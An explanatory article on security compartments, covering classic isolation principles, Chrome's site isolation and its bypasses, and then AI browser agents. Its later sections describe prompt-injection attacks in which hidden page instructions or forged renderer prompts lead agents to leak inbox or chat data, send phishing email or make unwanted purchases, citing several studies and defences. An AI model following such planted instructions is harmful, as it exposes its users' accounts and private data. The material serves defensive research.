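# Compartments for AI agents: how isolation limits damage and where it leaks

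## What a compartment is and what it can limit

In computer security, a compartment is a part of a system with its own data and permissions, isolated from the rest to keep a breach inside it from spreading. Compartments limit the damage from a breach but do little to prevent one. Web browsers and data centres use them, and developers now build them around AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a page or sending a message, and other software carries them out.

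The word "compartment" has been used in computer security since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined "complete isolation". A completely isolated system separates its principals (the users or other entities to which it grants permissions) into compartments between which "no flow of information or control is possible". Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system offering only this would give each user no more than a private computer. Because most people want some sharing, the tutorial describes a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in it and a guard at the door.

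Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three washing machines. The agent opens shops and review sites in the user's own browser, where the user is also logged in to mail, a bank and a code repository (an online store for a software project's source code). An agent session is one run of an agent on a task, with the context, tools, files and logins it has during that run. A compartment's boundary is the mechanism that enforces it, such as a separate process or a separate machine. Here the whole browser is one compartment, and no boundary separates the agent's shopping from the user's bank account. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which data or authority passes from one compartment to another, such as a network connection or a shared folder. A compartment's blast radius is everything that an attacker can read, change or destroy after breaching it.

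Here the blast radius includes the mail archive, the bank account and the source code. If the agent works in a second browser with no logins, a breach exposes the shopping request, the pages the agent has opened and little else, and the comparison is just as good. If the user then asks the agent to order the best machine and mail the receipt to a landlord, the agent needs logins, and the blast radius grows again.

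A compartment can also give an agent more access than its list of logins suggests. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "domain" for the set of objects that a principal can directly access at a given moment, but they recognized that a principal may be able to gain access to more. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file, they wrote, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the rule about who has access, then who can change that rule, and so on. Similarly, many services today send password-reset links by email, so a compartment that holds only an email login may still let the agent get into other accounts.

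### Logins and the same-origin policy

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, mostly carries no information over from one request to the next. After a user signs in, the server therefore sends a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and automatically returns with later requests. The cookie typically holds a session token, a string that identifies the signed-in user. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current specification, gives a sixteen-character string as its example. The server usually treats whoever presents the token as the user. If the server has set an expiry date for the cookie, the login can survive a restart, so the compartment may still hold a login from last week's visit to a bank's website when the agent starts work today.

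A browser full of such tokens needs internal barriers, and the main one is the same-origin policy, which forbids a page from reading data that belongs to another origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port (the number that picks out one service on a host). If any of the three differs, the origin differs. The scheme matters because an attacker on the network can tamper with the unencrypted version of a site, and if both versions shared an origin, the tampered page could access the encrypted one. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards body W3C, describes the policy's general purpose as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

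The same-origin policy forbids a page to read from another origin but broadly allows it to send. W3C explains that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, without which there would be no web. Allowing pages to send makes possible a family of attacks called cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page causes the browser to send a request to a site where the user has an open session. Origins are also coarse. Barth notes that when all students at a university publish on one host, their sites share an origin. Cookies don't follow origin boundaries, since all the ports on a host share them.

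The same-origin policy leaves a larger gap in the running example, because it restricts the scripts inside a page but not the person using the browser. That person can read a balance in one tab and type it into another, and the policy alone does not stop an agent from doing the same in their place.

### How text becomes action

In Barth's account, browsers also use a file's declared type to decide how much authority it has. An HTML document has the full authority of its origin, while an image is passive and has none. A site that must display a stranger's contribution can therefore lower the risk by serving it as an image.

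A language model has no equivalent of the file type. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's choice at step *t* as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *f* is the language model, *a*ₜ is the next action, *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ is memory that persists between tasks. The tilde means that the model samples the action from a probability distribution that depends on everything to the right of the bar. A web page enters through *Tr*, as the result of the action "open this page", and can then influence every later action. The formula does not rank the user's request above a sentence in a product review. Training can make a model more likely to favour the user, but cannot guarantee that it will.

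This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Siu and colleagues use the example of a cooking assistant whose user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. Suppose a recipe blog includes an instruction for AI assistants to add a jar of the blog's own honey to the basket, and the assistant buys the honey even though the recipe doesn't use any. This meets both parts of their definition, because the instruction came from an unauthorised source and the action did not serve the user's task. If the assistant buys two lemons because the same blog lists them as ingredients, the blog's text has also led to a purchase, but nothing is wrong because the user asked for the ingredients.

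A filter that looks for instructions in web pages will either block legitimate work or let some attacks through. Siu and colleagues argue that a defence needs information about which input caused an action, where that input came from and what the user wanted. They concede that this information is not explicitly available and has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. This seems to me the best reason to put agents in compartments. If nobody can reliably tell a hijacked action from a legitimate one, it makes sense to limit what any action can reach.

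Ordinary software has a version of this problem too. In cross-site scripting, for example, a website carelessly mixes a stranger's text into its pages, and that text can run as a script with the site's full authority. But this is a programming mistake that can be corrected. A mail program doesn't make a bank transfer when it displays a message asking for one, because its code has no step that leads from reading to paying. An agent with mail and bank logins can always take that step, so it can wrongly make the transfer even if its code has no bugs.

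Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey research on such failures in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They sort it by where isolation first fails: between user and agent, between agent and tool, between decision and execution, between one agent and another, or between the whole system and its environment. They argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often have the same structural cause, and that explicit boundaries enforced by the system protect better than written instructions to the model. A classification cannot prove this, but it helps explain how harm spreads. For example, a bad instruction that reaches shared memory can remain there after the session that read it ends, and other agents may later mistake it for trusted reasoning.

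### Least privilege and least common mechanism

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles. Two of them apply directly to where to put the boundaries between compartments.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. A designer can often work out this set in advance for a conventional program, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks for in each session. Comparing washing machines requires access to public pages, while checking whether a refund has arrived requires a view of one bank statement and no power to make payments. The privileges therefore have to fit the session. An ordinary login is poorly suited to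 this because its cookie usually lets the agent do everything the user can do on the site.

Under the principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and depend on, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. A shared mechanism must also satisfy its most demanding user. When a new function could go in either the supervisor, which is the privileged core that serves everyone, or a library that each user can replace, Saltzer and Schroeder advise putting it in the library. Two agent sessions that have separate browsers but share a download folder and long-term memory fall short of this principle, however good the browsers are.

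The tutorial treats these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Another of the eight, that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely, can conflict with strict separation. A user who has to sign in again for each of ten errands may well run all ten in the browser where they are already signed in to everything.

### The confinement problem

Isolating a program from other people's data does not control what it does with the data it is given. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data. If the service does its work badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but there will generally be no sign if it leaks the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to confine an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data.

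Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak data to its owner. The service could remember the data until its owner called it, write it to a permanent file, put it in a temporary file that the owner could read, or send the owner a message. It could also signal through the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once, or by varying the load it put on the machine. Finally, it could encode information in the bill, which the owner has to receive. Restricting the bill's format would reduce that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but tens of bits can be enough to leak a six-digit login code, which contains just under twenty.

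He grouped these routes into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information at all. He dismissed the simplest fix, forbidding a confined program to call any other program, as quite impractical. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could accept or refuse the job.

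An agent that reads the web can leak information through its page requests, since each one reveals to some server at least which page the agent wanted. Masking this channel would mean fixing the list of pages before the agent reads anything private. That would close most of the channel, but the agent could no longer follow a promising link.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes harm done by an honest program, unlike Lampson's service, which works for a dishonest owner. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The billing file was in the same directory, and one user gave its name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had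 permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them, and a list of forbidden files would need revision whenever someone added a sensitive one. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user's for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A program like this, with legitimate authority that someone else tricks it into using on their behalf, is called a confused deputy.

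Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would hand over a capability for the file where they wanted debugging output, so they could not direct the output to the billing records unless they held a capability for those. Web logins separate naming from permission. A page supplies the address and the browser supplies the cookie, which makes cross-site request forgery possible. Barth calls this separation "ambient authority".

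The agent in the user's browser is a deputy of the same kind, because it can take its target from a stranger's text and act on it with the user's logins. Capabilities would help, since an agent cannot use authority it does not hold, but they would help less than they helped Hardy. His compiler's code fixed which capability went with which output, whereas an agent that holds several capabilities chooses between them based on what it reads, including the stranger's text.

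### Broken boundaries and permitted channels

Compartments fail in two ways. A flaw in the mechanism can let code inside reach something it should not. Harm can also pass through a permitted channel while the boundary holds. Tymshare lost its billing records this way, even though its operating system enforced its rules correctly.

The distinction determines how a failure can be fixed. Suppose the user moves the shopping agent into a virtual machine, a software computer with its own operating system, and signs in to mail there so that the agent can send receipts. If a hostile page exploits a bug to escape from the virtual machine, the maker can issue a patch. If the page persuades the agent to forward a private message, there is no bug to patch and stronger isolation would not help, because the agent used a login it had been given for sending mail. The user would have to remove the login,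 restrict the recipients or approve each message, each of which would make the agent less useful.

A boundary can also fail even when the agent's permissions are tight. An agent with no logins of its own may open a page that exploits a flaw in the browser and reads data from the user's other sites. Careful permissions for the agent don't help in this case. A stronger boundary helps, such as site isolation, which runs pages from different websites in different operating-system processes. An estimate of expected damage, roughly the chance of each breach times what it exposes, has to include both boundary failures and misused permissions.

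Covert channels fall between the two. Nobody permitted them, so they count as broken boundaries, but closing one can slow the whole machine. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert ones carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". Closing an agent's legitimate channels takes hardly any computing time, but it stops the agent from reading pages and sending messages, which is the work the user wanted done.

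## Site isolation in web browsers

Site isolation relies on the operating system to keep processes apart. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read. Google turned on site isolation for desktop Chrome users in 2018.

Before site isolation, Chrome displayed pages and ran their scripts in low-privilege renderer processes, while a more privileged browser process handled files, devices and the network. An attacker who took over a renderer could not easily install malware on the computer. But pages from several sites could share a renderer, and the renderer's own code enforced the same-origin policy between them. If a review page embedded a frame from the user's bank, both could end up in one process, where a bug could expose the bank's data to the review page.

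### Two kinds of attacker

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe the design they built at Google and the two attackers it assumes. The renderer exploit attacker has used a bug to take control of a renderer process and can run any code there, read all its memory and send the browser process false messages, such as a request for another site's cookies. The memory disclosure attacker can read the renderer's memory but cannot send false messages.

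Bugs that allow the first kind of attack are common. *Site Isolation*, a status page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reports between five and fifteen potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each of five consecutive Chrome releases. Chromium's developers therefore assume that a determined attacker will find a way into a renderer.

The second kind of attack needs no bug in the browser. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts running that path before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, uses these traces to read memory that the program should not be able to read, and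 a script on a web page can carry it out. Spectre is a side-channel attack, meaning that it leaks data through timing, caches or other physical effects instead of through an interface.

Browser makers first responded by reducing the precision of the clocks that scripts can use and by changing how the browser compiles scripts. Reis and colleagues found both remedies inadequate, because a script can build a precise clock in many ways and a compiler cannot easily block every variant of the attack. Some of the compiler changes also slowed certain workloads by up to 15%. Site isolation instead moves other sites' data out of a page's process, on the assumption that the page may be able to read everything there. With site isolation in place, Chrome's developers could restore the precise clocks and remove the compiler changes. Chrome still depends on the processor and operating system to stop attacks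 that read memory across processes.

### How Chrome assigns pages to processes

When a page or frame goes to a new address, the browser process first works out which site the address belongs to. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain name, without subdomains or port, so https://bar.foo.example.com:8000 belongs to the site https://example.com. Chrome's developers chose this unit, which is coarser than an origin, because pages on different subdomains of one site could change the setting document.domain to read each other's contents. Pages changed this setting in up to 13.4% of page loads, and separating those pages could have broken them.

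The browser process then finds or starts a renderer process for that site and locks the renderer to it. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser process sets the lock before any of the site's content loads and never changes it to another site. The timing matters because the first content to arrive might contain an exploit. When a user follows a link from one site to another, the browser therefore has to swap processes within the same tab. To hide the delay, Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network and keeps a spare process ready.

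Pages from the same site can share a process. When Chrome loads a cross-site frame, it looks for an existing process for that frame's site. It does the same for whole tabs once the number of processes passes a limit based on the computer's memory. On desktop, Chrome exceeds that limit rather than put two websites in one process.

Embedded frames required the largest changes. Reis and colleagues give the example of a page with three documents from a.com and one from b.com, which needs two renderer processes. Each renderer keeps placeholders for the frames it does not hold. A message from an a.com script to the b.com frame goes to the placeholder, then to the browser process, and then to the b.com renderer. A separate process combines the images of the frames, because otherwise one site might be able to read what another had drawn on the screen. Searching a page for a word also had to change.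 The browser process now collects the matches from each renderer, and it must not reveal to one site whether the word appeared in another's frame.

### How the browser process checks requests

Separate memory is enough against an attacker who can only read memory, but one who controls a renderer can also request data from the browser process. The browser process therefore checks requests for cookies, stored data, saved passwords and permissions against the lock on the renderer that sent them. A renderer locked to the review site should not receive the bank's cookies, even if it claims to represent the bank. A properly working renderer's own checks would prevent such a request, so the browser process can treat one as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down. Some login cookies are marked as unreadable by scripts, and Chrome keeps these out of renderer processes altogether.

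Chromium calls this a "jail" check. On phones, where Chrome leaves some renderers unlocked to save memory, a "citadel" check stops the unlocked ones from reaching an isolated site's data.

Chrome can also give a renderer a connection tied to one site from the start, so the renderer cannot form a request for another site's data. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the connection both identifies the data and grants permission to use it.

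Responses from other sites need a separate check, because the web lets any page load images and scripts from anywhere. A hostile page could request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. The browser could not display it, but the statement would already be in the renderer's memory, where either attacker could read it. Chrome prevents this with cross-origin read blocking. Its network code checks each response before it reaches the renderer and withholds web pages and JSON and XML data unless the other site's server has permitted sharing.

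Servers often label their files wrongly, and some send scripts labelled as web pages. Chrome therefore checks the beginning of a response and blocks it only if the contents match the label, or if the server sends a header that tells browsers to trust its labels. Reis and colleagues report that blocking by label alone would have stopped 20% of responses, and that checking the contents as well reduced this to below 1%. However, Chrome lets through responses whose labels it can't confirm. It also allows images, media, scripts and style sheets from other sites, so a site that puts private data in those files must protect them itself.

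### What site isolation costs

The project took five years, and about 350 people changed or added some 450,000 lines of code. Google introduced it in stages, first separating web content from browser extensions and then letting companies choose particular sites to isolate. In October 2018, after the desktop launch, Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Windows users with and without site isolation over two weeks.

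| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---:|---:|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same for the back and forward buttons, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

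With site isolation, the number of processes rose by up to about half, but total memory use rose by only 9–13% because each process held less. Page loads slowed by at most 2.25%. Going back or forward slowed more, since those pages often load from the cache, with no network delay during which the browser can start a process.

Site isolation added more overhead when Reis and colleagues loaded single pages in an otherwise empty browser. One gaming site needed ten processes and used 89% more memory. Ordinary users have several tabs open, so an embedded frame can often join an existing process. An agent session that starts a fresh browser for a single page has fewer processes to reuse, so its overhead may be closer to that of the single-page test.

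Site isolation broke few websites. The developers received around 20 reports of bugs in the implementation, none serious enough to make them turn the feature off. One lasting change affects pages that resize a frame and then send it a message, since the message can now arrive before the new size does. An embedded frame can also crash while the page around it keeps working, which most users would probably prefer to losing the whole page.

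Extensions caused a different problem because many of them fetched data from other sites through scripts they inserted into web pages. Those scripts run inside the page's renderer, so the browser process could not distinguish their requests from an attacker's. Chrome's developers had to ask extension authors to move the requests into the extension's own process.

### Where site isolation applies

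Site isolation launched for all sites on desktop in Chrome 67, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. At first it defended mainly against attackers who could only read memory. Chrome 77 extended the defence to fully compromised renderers in 2019, once the browser process had enough of the checks it needed.

Chrome 77 also brought site isolation to Android, but only for sites that users log in to and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. Oskov (2019) explains in the slides *Site Isolation* that phones are a harder case because they usually have a single active tab and so few chances to share processes. Isolating only the sites that users log in to kept the extra memory use to about 3–5%. Chrome 92 extended isolation to sites where users sign in through another company's login service.

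Chrome for iOS has no site isolation because it uses Apple's WebKit engine. Android WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages, also lacks it. An agent that browses through WebView therefore lacks a boundary that it would have in Chrome on a laptop.

Firefox introduced site isolation in 2021. When Drescher, Klein and Johns examined it for *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?* (2026), Firefox still lacked cross-origin read blocking, though its developers were working on a full version. Safari did not yet put embedded frames from different sites in separate processes, but its developers had begun to build site isolation.

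### The bypass record

Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome's developers received reports of 94 bugs that let a page get around the same-origin policy and read another origin's documents. Site isolation defends against all bugs of this kind, except in attacks within one site or on data it does not protect. In the six months after its launch, they received two such reports, down from nine in the six months before, and site isolation mitigated both. These numbers are small, and Reis and colleagues expected researchers to turn to flaws in site isolation itself.

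Drescher and colleagues later went through 1,328 bug reports for Chrome and Firefox and found 39 vulnerabilities that allowed a bypass of site isolation. They could not classify all of them because some reports remain hidden. They attributed 28 to missing checks, where the browser process answered a renderer's request without verifying that it came from the right site, and four to checks that could fail. In six more, the browser process did check but associated the renderer or frame with the wrong site.

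A page can create blob URLs, which are temporary addresses for data it holds. Chrome did not check that a renderer was registering these addresses under its own site's name, so a compromised renderer could get its script to run as part of another site. Chrome's developers added the check, then had to fix cases where the browser skipped it while a renderer was shutting down. Chrome also had no access check on the clipboard, so any compromised renderer could read what the user had copied.

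In all these cases the operating system kept the processes' memory separate. The data leaked because the privileged browser process released it or acted on a false claim, which is why Drescher and colleagues describe the browser process as a potential confused deputy. Each of the many browser features that accept requests from renderers needs its own correct check.

Most of the bypasses required the attacker to have taken over a renderer first, so attacking another site this way took two flaws. Google has since tried to make renderers harder to take over with the V8 heap sandbox, which separates the memory that scripts use from more trusted data inside the renderer. Corrupting the scripts' memory therefore does not immediately give an attacker control of the trusted data. Bars and Schloegel (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault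 Injection*, note that such mechanisms have had surprisingly little security testing despite protecting billions of users.

Drescher and colleagues also ran automated tests on recent versions of both browsers for a month and found four more problems. The worst, in Firefox, let a compromised renderer load any site into its own process and take full control of the user's session on that site. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it within three months. Two of the less severe problems were also in Firefox, which lacked read blocking and sent every address the user visited to all renderer processes so that pages could colour visited links. The other was in Chrome, where a site could read the name that the previous site had given to the same window.

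### Side channels between pages

Some leaks remain even if every check works. Reis and colleagues counted five side channels that worked across processes among the reports Chrome received after the launch. These relied on the timing of events, such as when a frame finishes loading, which can reveal something about the frame's contents. Another 14 reports concerned theft of other sites' images or media, which Chrome does not keep out of a page's process.

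Site isolation has also created new side channels. The web-tracking survey *SoK* (2025) cites research in which it introduced timing differences that pages could observe across origins. The survey also describes how trackers can use browser caches, including the one for tab icons, to recognise a user on different sites. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise shared mechanisms such as these caches. Separating the caches by site would close the channel, but the browser would have to re-download more files.

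Researchers have also continued to find processor side channels. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper on timing attacks in the cloud, cites recent attacks that read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome on Apple's M2 and M3 processors. They exploited a newer kind of guessing, in which the processor predicts the values it will load from memory. Other researchers used a variant of Spectre to steal login tokens from web applications in Firefox. Site isolation limits what data is in a page's process, but it was never meant to stop the page from reading that process, so what a page can read depends on what else Chrome has put there.

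### Spook.js and the grain of the compartment

*Spook.js* (Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022) presented a Spectre attack that could read the whole memory of a Chrome renderer. It exposed other pages' data because Chrome's site isolation allowed pages under one registered domain to share a process, even if they were on different subdomains, which the same-origin policy keeps separate.

A university, for example, may host personal home pages and its staff payroll portal on different subdomains of the same domain. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a hostile home page could recover bank account numbers and pay data from a payroll portal open in another tab. They found similar problems at hosting services, where many customers' pages shared one domain. Google stored images uploaded to private accounts under a domain that it also used for personal websites.

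Extensions could share a process too, once a user's extensions took up a third of Chrome's process limit. Agarwal and colleagues used an extension with no permissions to read passwords from the password manager LastPass, including the master password that unlocks all the others. In response, Chrome 92 isolated all extensions from each other.

Daniel Genkin, one of the paper's authors, did not think the attack had broken site isolation. In The Record's *New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature*, he said that "sites that are properly isolated remain out of reach" and blamed the assumption that all pages in a domain trust each other. The paper is more cautious. It says the attack does not work across unrelated domains, but that it is "not clear" such domains are safe from each other, given how many attacks of this type researchers have found.

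Chrome's process boundary held in these experiments. The data leaked because the grain of the compartments, meaning how finely a system divides its data among them, was too coarse to separate two parties that had no reason to trust each other. A stronger boundary around their shared compartment would not have protected the university's staff.

Website owners can divide their domains into smaller isolated sites without waiting for browser makers. A hosting service can add its domain to the Public Suffix List, a public list of domains whose subdomains are controlled by different people. Chrome then treats each customer's subdomain as a separate site. The code-hosting service Bitbucket did this for its customers' pages after Agarwal and colleagues reported the problem. A service can also move scripts written by users to a domain that holds nothing private.

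Chrome could isolate all pages by origin instead of by site, but this would require more processes and break some websites. Breakage is less of a concern now that Chromium disables changes to document.domain unless a site opts out. Users and administrators can already request isolation by origin, but desktop Chrome still locks processes by site by default. Even isolation by origin would not separate the students' pages in Barth's example of a university that publishes them all on one host.

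For an agent, the website may be the wrong unit of isolation. A session that compares washing machines needs to read several sites, and neither separate processes nor the same-origin policy stops the agent from carrying text between them. Two sessions may also use the same site, for example if one browses a shop while the other handles a refund from it. Site isolation does not protect these sessions from each other, and if they run in the same browser profile, they also share its cookies. Chromium never lets pages from different profiles share a renderer process, so giving each session its own profile would separate them.

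## AI agents that work across websites

Site isolation keeps one website from reading another's data, but people often ask a browser agent to move data between sites. Google launched such an agent, auto browse, in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of planning a family trip, for which the agent compares prices across several airline and hotel sites. Because such an agent can read one site and act on another with the user's logins, it can undo much of what site isolation achieves, even if every process boundary holds.

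### An email that crosses the boundary

*Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 security conference paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes an ordinary task that spans two websites. A user of BrowserOS, an open-source browser based on Chromium with a built-in agent, has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the agent to email someone a summary of the article.

The article and Gmail run in separate renderer processes. The agent has a content script in each process, a small program that can read and change the page. A separate background process contains the background script that runs the agent and the panel where the user types requests.

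The panel sends the user's request to the background script, which forwards it to a language model on a remote server. The content script in the article's renderer supplies the article's text, which the background script passes to the model to summarize. The content script in Gmail's renderer then enters the summary into a new message and presses the send button. Messages between these processes pass through the browser process, which checks where they came from.

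Neither renderer has read the other's memory, and the news site has not received Gmail's cookies. Gmail's server receives a normal request from a logged-in user. But text from the news site has reached the user's mail account, and it could have influenced everything the model did after reading it. If someone has hidden instructions in the article, the agent may also send data from the inbox to a stranger.

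### Forged requests from a compromised page

Lee and colleagues studied an attacker who has already taken over the renderer process that displays a hostile page, a threat Chrome's designers had planned for. They report that from January 2023 to December 2025, an average of at least one published Chrome flaw every two months let an attacker run arbitrary code in a renderer. In ordinary Chrome, the attacker would then need a second flaw to reach the user's other sites, but this was often unnecessary when the browser had an agent.

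The study covered two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions, including Sider, which had six million users. All nine were vulnerable to at least one of two attacks. In one, the compromised renderer sent the background process a forged request, and the agent carried it out as if the user had typed it. Every product accepted such requests except WebPilot, which could only read and summarise pages, so an attacker had little to request.

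In the other attack, the renderer requested data the agent had stored. All nine products leaked some, such as the user's email address, chat history or key for a paid language-model service. Lee and colleagues used an old version of Chromium with known bugs to obtain the abstract of a submitted paper from a test copy of a conference website. They also made an agent send a phishing email from its user's account, with wording based on the user's earlier chats.

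They traced these results to two root causes. The background scripts did not check where a prompt came from, although the browser process labels each message with its sender's origin. The agents' stored data also lacked access control, so content scripts inside web pages' renderers could read it. One extension, HARPA AI, kept its data in storage that the same-origin policy protects, but its background process acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and gave the data to content scripts on request.

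Lee and colleagues propose four guidelines for developers:

- Accept prompts only from the agent's own panel, and use the browser process's label to check this. A compromised renderer cannot forge the label.
- Close the agent's storage to content scripts. If they need something, the background process can supply it from a list of harmless items, such as the colour theme.
- Keep that list short, and do any work that involves secrets in the background process. Sider let content scripts read the user's service key just to check that a model was available.
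- Protect the user's prompt from instructions hidden in web pages.

The first three call for ordinary programming fixes. The fourth is harder to fix because the hostile text arrives through a channel the agent needs for its work. Lee and colleagues kept page content away from the part of the agent that makes plans, and had a second model compare each action with the plan and the user's request. In tests on 100 tasks, this reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in an extension called Nanobrowser. BrowserOS's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by nearly a third, from 20% to 14%, while Nanobrowser's barely changed. The hidden instructions in these tests called for only one action, opening a web address, because longer ones had failed in earlier trials.

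After Lee and colleagues reported the flaws, BrowserOS's developers replaced the background script with a server program on the user's computer. The new program did not check where prompts came from either, and a hostile page could now send it forged prompts without first taking over a renderer. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported that malicious extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

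### Old web attacks in a new form

Attackers can also misuse an agent without exploiting a renderer bug. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security company Trail of Bits described how it had done this to several browsers. It did not name the products because their makers had declined to coordinate disclosure.

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context is the agent's conversation history and local state. The third-party servers run the language model. The browsing origins are the websites the user interacts with, each with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites. The agent's tools can cause four kinds of violation by moving data between these zones.

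| Violation | How data moves | Example from the email task |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From an untrusted source into the chat | The agent reads the article |
| Context in | From the user's sites into the chat | The agent reads the inbox |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into the user's sites | The agent writes a draft in Gmail |
| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains part of the chat |

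The agent may need to do most of these things to finish the task, but the danger grows when an attacker can combine them. With injection alone, Trail of Bits made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Combining injection with context out leaked the user's chat. With context in as well, the agent fetched private data from a site where the user was logged in and sent it elsewhere.

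Trail of Bits compares the false answer to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious link makes a website run the attacker's script. In another attack, a direct message on Instagram caused the agent to leak contact names or pieces of other messages when the user asked for a summary. This resembles persistent cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's script is stored on the site and runs when a victim loads the page.

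Stealing data from a logged-in site through an agent resembles cross-site request forgery, because the agent's requests carry the user's cookies. It is worse in that the agent can read the site's reply and pass it on, whereas the same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading it.

Many agentic browsers also run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, according to Trail of Bits. That makes the compromised renderer in Lee and colleagues' study more likely in practice.

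### Tests of current browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Four agents (ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet) could read a frame from another origin embedded in a page. Brave's Leo, Copilot in Edge and Firefox's AI mode could not. Frames from other sites seldom contain secrets on today's web, so the greater worry is an advertisement with hidden instructions that make the agent leak the contents of the surrounding page.

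Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas to leak data from a frame to the surrounding page and from the page to the frame. The other three agents that could read frames refused to follow the instructions on the test pages, but their access would have allowed the same leaks if an injection had worked. In such browsers, the same-origin policy protects data only as well as the model resists prompt injection. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked an end-to-end injection attack. The objection has some force, because the researchers asked the agents to do what a page said, which is easier than hijacking an unrelated task.

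*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed. The agents first handled private data on one imitation website, such as a bank or an airline, and then visited another that contained hidden instructions to reveal it. Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs in total. Comet and three open-source agents also leaked data often.

Without hidden instructions, the agents leaked nothing when they visited one page after the other. But data could leak without an attack if the page with the private data was embedded in the other site's page. When the user asked for a summary of everything in view to be entered into a text box on the outer page, BrowserOS copied the embedded page's data into the box every time. Wang and colleagues also tested five programs that detect hidden instructions, and none had both a low rate of missed attacks and a low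 rate of false alarms.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's main structural defence limits which sites an agent can use during a task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the design Agent Origin Sets. The agent's planning model proposes origins, and a gating function decides which are relevant to the user's task. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly.

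Each approved origin is either read-only or read-writable. The agent can read pages from both kinds, but it can click and type only on read-writable ones. Chrome does not show the model frames from any other origin, and data the agent has read can go only to read-writable origins. Pages the user explicitly shares are also available, but they cannot add new origins without the gating function's approval.

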